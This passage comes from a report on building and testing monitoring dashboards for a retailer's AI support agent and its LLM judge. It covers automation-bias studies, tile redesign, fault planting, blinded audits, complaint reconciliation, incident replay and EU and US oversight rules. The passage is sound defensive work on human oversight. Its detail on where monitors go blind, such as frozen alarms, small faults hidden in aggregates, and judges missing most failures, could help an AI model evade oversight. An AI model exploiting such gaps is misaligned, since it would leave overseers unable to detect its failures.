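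These results are good evidence against hiding a range to protect a dashboard's credibility. They don't show that an operator woken at night will respond to an uncertain warning as quickly as to a certain one, because no participant was woken to respond and a wrong choice cost at most a small bonus.

### Automation bias

A reader can also trust a display too much. Automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated cue over contrary evidence, may explain why operators trusted the lamp at Three Mile Island and the lack of alarms at FirstEnergy. Recent experiments only partly support showing the automated system's confidence as a remedy.

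In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. Their 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle along with its confidence, judged whether the answer was right and found out immediately. The AI was right half the time. For some participants its confidence was too high or too low, and for one group it was reversed, so that higher confidence meant a wrong answer was more likely.

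| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 of 50 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, but 44% of those in the reversed group never adapted. The retailer's manager would learn much more slowly, because a tile with one new figure a day would take seven weeks to provide 50 trials, and the manager would have to see the true failure rate after each one. The manager can't be expected to learn from experience to correct a badly calibrated range, so the engineers have to check it against later evidence.

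*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people relied on an AI too little, the opposite of automation bias. Participants in the 2026 experiment answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by accepting every answer. Their confidence rose even though the explanations did not improve their accuracy. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the result is a warning that encouraging people to doubt an AI can make them reject correct answers.

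More specific explanations may work better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes by 12%. The paper also cites earlier findings that explanations help more when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general terms.

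This is a reason for the retailer to link the tile to the flagged conversations rather than add a paragraph about how the judge works. The retailer could also put the number of customers who wrote again about the same problem next to the failure rate. That number doesn't depend on the judge, so it could show readers evidence that contradicts the failure rate. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement.

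### Rebuilding the tile

All this information could slow people down. In Beringer and Ball's simulator study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, pilots spent more time looking at sharper radar images than at coarser ones. In the timestamp experiment, however, direct age was both the most accurate format and the fastest. This may be because readers don't have to calculate anything with direct age, whereas a sharper image gives them more to inspect. The tile should therefore show only what could change the manager's next action, in a form that needs no arithmetic, and leave the rest to the page behind it.

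The engineers can rebuild "Failures 1.0%, updated 1 minute ago" in six steps:

1. Replace the 1.0% with the estimated range for all conversations, 2% to 7%, and mark the 2% limit on the same scale. The limit now applies to the estimated failure rate instead of the judge's flags.
2. Replace the refresh time with the ages of the judged conversations and the human labels. The labels now come from last week's reviews, and the oldest of the reviewed conversations is eight days old.
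3. Add the coverage counts.
4. Add the judge's version and the time since it last changed.
5. Add a separate state for "unknown", with its own appearance.
6. Link the range to the conversations behind it, including the failures that reviewers found among unflagged conversations, and to the lineage record.

The table shows the result, along with the support for each part.

| Part | What the manager sees | Support |
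|---|---|---|
| Range | "Wrong or missing answers, all regions together: 2% to 7%" | Experiments on other tasks, including those of Fernandes and colleagues and van der Bles and colleagues |
| Age | "Conversations up to 34 hours old, human reviews up to 8 days old" | The timestamp experiment for the format; design judgement for showing the oldest input |
| Coverage | "20 flagged, 2,000 graded, 2,000 sampled, 100,000 handled" | Design judgement |
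| Judge | "Prompt version 7, unchanged for 21 days" | Design judgement |
| State | "Over limit", in amber | Design judgement, informed by past accidents |
| Link | "See the conversations" | Indirect, from *AI, Take the Wheel* |

Coverage and the judge's version describe the quality of the evidence, which is harder to express as a range. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people respond to this kind of information. The retailer could test the effect of these two lines by giving half its staff a tile without them and comparing how often each group notices a planted fault.

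The rebuilt tile is amber, although it describes the same agent and the same conversations as the green one. The lower end of the range is 2.2% before rounding, so even the most favourable rate in the range is over the limit. Four states cover the possible results:

| State | Appearance | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Over limit | Amber | The whole range is above 2% |
| Unknown | Grey stripes, with the reason | There is no valid range, an input is too old, or too many grades are missing |
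| Unclear | Plain white | The range includes 2% |
| Within limit | Green | The whole range is below 2% |

Every state needs a word as well as a colour, because some readers can't distinguish the colours. A tile marked unknown should show the reason, such as "no grades since yesterday". If it also shows the last valid range, the range should be in small type with its age, so that nobody mistakes it for current.

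The retailer has to decide how many missing grades are too many. If 40 of the 2,000 sampled conversations had no grade and all 40 were failures, they alone would make up 2% of the sample. Forty is therefore a reasonable but cautious cut-off, since the ungraded conversations are unlikely to all be failures.

These rules make it hard for a tile to turn green. Even if reviewers found no failures in 200 unflagged conversations, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.5% among them, which leaves little room for the failures that the judge flags. Pooling five weeks of reviews would help. If people found 10 failures in 1,000 random conversations, the range would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the tile could be green. But the oldest reviews would then be more than a month old, and they would be weak evidence about an agent that had changed since. Basing a green tile on recent evidence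 requires more reviews each week.

### One colour for many parts

A manager responsible for several systems may reasonably want one colour for each, to decide where to look first. But that colour can mislead, depending on how the software combines the statuses of a system's parts. If the software calculates the share of parts that are green, a system with 19 green parts and one dead monitor scores 95%, which most people would consider good. If it ignores parts without data, the same system scores 100%.

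A safer rule is to go down the table of states from the top and give the system the first state that any required part has. If any required part is over its limit, the system is "over limit". If none is over its limit but at least one is unknown, the system is "unknown". The system is green only when every required part is green.

| Required parts | Whole system |
|---|---|
| 20 green | Within limit |
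| 19 green, 1 unknown | Unknown |
| 18 green, 1 over limit, 1 unknown | Over limit, with a note that 1 part is unknown |
| 19 green, 1 absent from the results | Unknown |
| No results at all | Unknown |

The last two rows require a fixed list of parts. In many programming languages, a test of whether every item in an empty list is green returns "true", because no item fails the test. A program that lost all its results could therefore show the whole system as green. To prevent this, the program should start from the list of required parts, mark each one unknown, and change that state only when a valid, current result arrives.

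The rule applies at every level. If the software combines regions into countries and countries into a worldwide status, an unknown region must make each combined status unknown unless a known problem overrides it. The screen should also show which part determined the colour, so that the manager doesn't have to open twenty tiles to find it.

Managers may object that the whole system will be shown as unknown too often. If each of 20 parts lacked valid data 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be unknown about 33% of the time. People could learn to ignore the grey stripes, just as they ignore false alarms. The retailer should shorten the list of required parts to those whose failure would harm customers and show the others separately, rather than turn unknown parts green, which would hide the problem. With five required parts, the whole would be unknown about 10% of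 the time. If their monitors also lacked valid data only 0.5% of the time, that would fall to about 2.5%.

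## Testing the monitoring and accounting for it

The retailer's rebuilt tile shows how old its data is, how many grades are missing and how high the failure rate could be. The software that produces these figures can break as easily as the software behind the old tile did. To find out whether the new tile would reveal a failing agent or a judge that has stopped working, someone has to create those conditions and check what the tile shows.

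### Evidence that monitoring tools work

Buying a monitoring product would not spare the retailer this work, because suppliers publish little evidence that their products detect real problems. Naveed and colleagues looked for such evidence in their review of 94 sources. Sixteen of these described only practices and challenges. The other 78 presented a monitoring method or tool:

| How the source tested its method or tool | Sources |
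|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| On a public dataset | 11 |
| On a private dataset | 11 |
| With practitioners in a controlled study | 2 |
| On a system in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of monitoring tools. On these sites, Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product and Superwise reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs, but neither number measures how many failures the product missed.

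A tool with no published evaluation may still be good, since companies may test in private and few would print an error rate on a product page. The evaluations that are published mostly measure how well and how quickly software detects a problem, and rarely whether anyone made a better decision as a result. The retailer's own tests should therefore continue until a person has responded.

Naveed and colleagues also recommend checking proxies against direct evidence. A team samples flagged and unflagged cases, then compares the proxy's results with later outcomes, expert reviews, complaints or incident reports. This shows which failures the proxy misses and when it is reliable enough to use. The retailer could do this in May with 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations from March, since most disputed charges would have arrived by then.

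Where no such evidence exists, they suggest comparing several metrics. This check is much weaker if the metrics share an input. For example, two models that are given the same transcript but not the returns policy can both mark a wrong answer as correct.

The review also suggests giving priority to uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases on which monitors disagree. This is a good way to find faults, but the retailer would have to leave these cases out of the failure rate or reweight them as Pinterest does. The review did not test these methods.

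### Planting known faults

The most direct test is to cause a fault on purpose and record whether and when the display changes. The retailer's engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the fault, the change that should appear and the deadline for it before starting.
2. Insert the fault as early in the chain as is safe. A false number typed into the final database tests only the tile.
3. Keep a separate list of planted conversations, so that staff can remove them from the figures later. Neither the judge nor the reviewers should be able to tell which ones they are.
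4. Record when the logs, the verdicts, the tile and the alarm changed, and when a person responded.
5. If the tile did not change, find the last stage that did. The fault in the monitoring lies just after it.
6. Remove the fault and check that the display recovers.

For the rebuilt tile, whose new figure is due at six each morning, a first set of tests might look like this:

| Planted fault | Correct response | Deadline |
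|---|---|---|
| Stop the judge overnight | "Unknown: no grades since yesterday", and an alarm to the owner | 7 a.m. |
| Block the grades of 100 of the 2,000 sampled conversations | "Unknown", because more than 40 grades are missing | 6 a.m. |
| Stop one region's logs | An alarm that names the region | 15 minutes |
| Replace 200 of the sampled conversations with known failures | About 58 flags instead of 20, and an alarm to the owner | 6 a.m. |

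If the judge still catches a fifth of failures, it will flag about 40 of the 200 planted ones and 18 of the other 1,800 conversations, which gives the 58 in the last row.

Engineers can run most of these tests on a copy of the monitoring, so the manager's figure stays correct. But a copy can't show whether the owner's phone rings, so the alarm needs an occasional test on the live system.

Switching a component off is also too easy a test on its own. In 2003, FirstEnergy's restart checks passed an alarm program that was running but frozen, so the retailer should freeze the judge as well as stop it. Naveed and colleagues want monitoring tests to include simultaneous faults in several parts of a system, because a monitor may raise an alarm about a symptom without identifying its cause.

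Planting one failure every hour checks that the judge is still working, but measuring its sensitivity takes many different failures. If the engineers plant 50 and the judge flags 10, its estimated sensitivity is 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. This estimate covers only the kinds of failure the engineers thought to plant.

### Reading cases marked healthy

A hand audit can find failures that nobody thought of. The auditor mixes a random sample of conversations the judge passed with ones it flagged, and hides the verdicts, because reviewers may read a conversation less carefully if they know it passed. Reviewers should also have the returns policy and the payment records. Otherwise they will miss the same failures as a judge that sees only the transcript.

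Such audits found the defects that Lumivate's shipping gate had let through and the type of failure that Meta's judges could not reliably detect.

Reviewers miss failures too, and a second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 1,000 random conversations without seeing each other's notes. A finds 30 failures, B finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. B found 10 of A's 30, which suggests that B catches about a third of all failures. If B's 20 are a third of the total, the total is 60:

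total = A's failures × B's failures / failures on both lists = 30 × 20 / 10 = 60

Together the reviewers found 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 different failures, so between them they missed about 20. The estimated failure rate is 6.0%, compared with 3.0% from A's list alone. The retailer's range of 2% to 7% assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure, so missed failures would make it too low.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate here is rough because it rests on only ten shared failures. A version of the formula for small samples gives 58 failures in total, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 77.

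The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, meaning that B is as likely to find a failure that A missed as one that A found. This is seldom true, because some failures are easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose the conversations contain 90 failures, 30 obvious and 60 subtle, and two reviewers each find 24 of the obvious ones and 6 of the subtle ones. Their lists of 30 would share about 20 failures, and the formula would give 30 × 30 / 20 = 45, half the true number. It is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

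Two mistakes can instead make the estimate too high. If A concentrates on refunds and B on product questions, their lists will hardly overlap. The estimate also rises if a reviewer lists conversations that were actually sound. If 6 of A's 30 failures were mistakes, the corrected total would be 24 × 20 / 10 = 48, not 60. The reviewers should therefore settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the total.

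### Comparing the dashboard with an independent record

Customers also find failures, and they leave records that the judge had no part in, such as complaints, disputed charges and refunds. A reconciliation compares these records with the dashboard:

1. Choose a record that none of the programs behind the dashboard writes or edits.
2. Select a period that both sources cover, and allow time for late complaints.
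3. Match individual cases by conversation or order number.
4. Investigate the cases that appear in only one source.

Matching individual cases works better than comparing totals. Leest and colleagues found that teams in four of their seven focus groups tracked outcomes such as conversion rates or prevented losses, but struggled to connect them to a particular model. A participant at an e-commerce company said it was hard to link a change in the model to a business figure that appears only at the end of a long chain. Sales can fall for many reasons, but a team can check whether a complaint about one conversation describes a real failure.

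Suppose staff confirm 300 complaints about wrong answers in a week. The judge grades only 2% of conversations, so its sample would have included about six of the 300. The engineers should have the judge grade all 300 conversations. If it flags 60, it catches 20% of the failures that customers complain about. It may catch a smaller share of the failures that nobody complains about.

Confirmed complaints also set a minimum for the failure rate. If the dashboard estimates at most 30 failures a day in one region and staff there confirm 50 in a day, the estimate is wrong. A low number of complaints is much weaker evidence that failures are rare, since customers who never learn that an answer was wrong have no reason to complain.

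Advani reconciled agents' messages with databases, and the retailer can test its unpaid-refunds tile in the same way. If a customer complains about a promised refund that the tile doesn't list, the program probably failed to detect the promise.

### Replaying past incidents

A replay feeds the stored data from a past incident through the current monitoring to see whether that monitoring would have caught the problem. Engineers release each record at the time it originally arrived. If they release it at the time of the event it describes, a late log will seem to have been available as soon as the event happened. They then compare the time of the first alarm with the time people noticed the incident.

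A replay can also show which part of a monitor failed. For example, NERC found that the regional operator's tool would have identified the danger in 2003 if its data had been current, so the fault was in the tool's data.

The retailer can also simulate incidents that other companies have had. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of one model's requests at first. A similar fault would affect about 16 of the retailer's 2,000 sampled conversations. Even if all 16 failed, the judge would flag only about three more conversations than usual, too few to notice on the main tile. The retailer would see the fault only in a slice for the affected servers.

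A replay should also include ordinary days. A monitor that catches the incident but also raises an alarm on 12 of 30 uneventful days hasn't passed. Engineers who adjust a threshold until it catches an old incident also need to test it on data they didn't use to adjust it. Naveed and colleagues recommend using data from a later period, since last year's traffic may no longer be typical.

### How often to test

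Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring schedule and the right balance between automated and human checks as open questions. If a monitor breaks at a random moment and the test always reveals it, testing every 30 days leaves the fault undetected for 15 days on average and 30 at most. The retailer could reasonably plant faults and reconcile complaints every month, and hold a two-reviewer audit and a replay every quarter. This schedule is a judgement, and a hospital would want to test more often.

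Changes matter more than the calendar. Naveed and colleagues point out that old thresholds, baselines and evaluators may stop representing acceptable behaviour when models, data or policies change, and they list systematic testing of monitors as an open problem. For the retailer, these changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt for the agent | Hand audit, because the judge may miss the new version's mistakes |
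| New model or prompt for the judge | Planted failures and replay |
| New query, filter or log format | Planted faults and reconciliation |
| New region or language | Planted failures and a hand audit in that region or language |
| Incident that the dashboard missed | Replay of that incident after the repair |

Changes in the lineage record can trigger most of these tests automatically. The program that compares each day's record with the previous one could open a task for the monitor's owner whenever a field changes. Until the owner completes the task, the tile could show the date of the last successful test.

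### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These probably include the lender's credit model from the earlier example but not the retailer's support agent. They also include a hospital's prediction model if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

The Act separates providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of their duties.

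| Article | Who has the duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 13, instructions for use | Provider | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Same two dates |
| 26, use and monitoring | Deployer | Same two dates |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limitations, monitor its operation, detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats that awareness as one part of effective oversight. Testers could assess it by planting a fault, showing overseers a green tile next to evidence of the failure, and recording whether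 they investigate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. A monitor that cannot detect problems weakens this duty, because it never gives the deployer reason to suspect a risk. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

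Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for the lender, whose loans take a year to reach their final outcome.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a template for that plan and a list of its required elements by February 2026. The amended Act instead calls for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

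The start date of Article 72 is uncertain in practice. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But this monitoring is meant to check whether a system complies with Chapter III requirements that don't apply yet. The rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so it is unclear what a provider would have to check before December 2027.

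The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged older model without taking on the new monitoring duties.

### The US position on medical devices

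The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on recommendations. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software encouraged manufacturers to plan how they would monitor a device's performance after sale. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure that performance in real use, but it set no new requirements. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, although the agency can require follow-up studies or surveillance for particular devices.

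Manufacturers must legally report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, but as under Article 26, someone has to notice the problem first.

### Disclosing what the monitoring misses

None of the four EU articles expressly requires anyone to disclose the limits of the monitoring itself, such as its coverage or a judge's sensitivity. The closest, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the instructions to describe a system's capabilities and the limitations of its performance. A provider could comply by stating how often a credit model is wrong, without mentioning that the dashboard sold with it leaves out refused applicants.

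Article 14 can reasonably be read as going further. Overseers can't "duly monitor" a system if they don't know that its judge misses four failures in five, so the provider would have to tell them. This reading is strongest when the provider supplies the dashboard as part of the system, and weakest when the deployer has built its own. The Commission could settle part of the question in its 2027 guidance by including a line in the template for what the monitoring can't detect.
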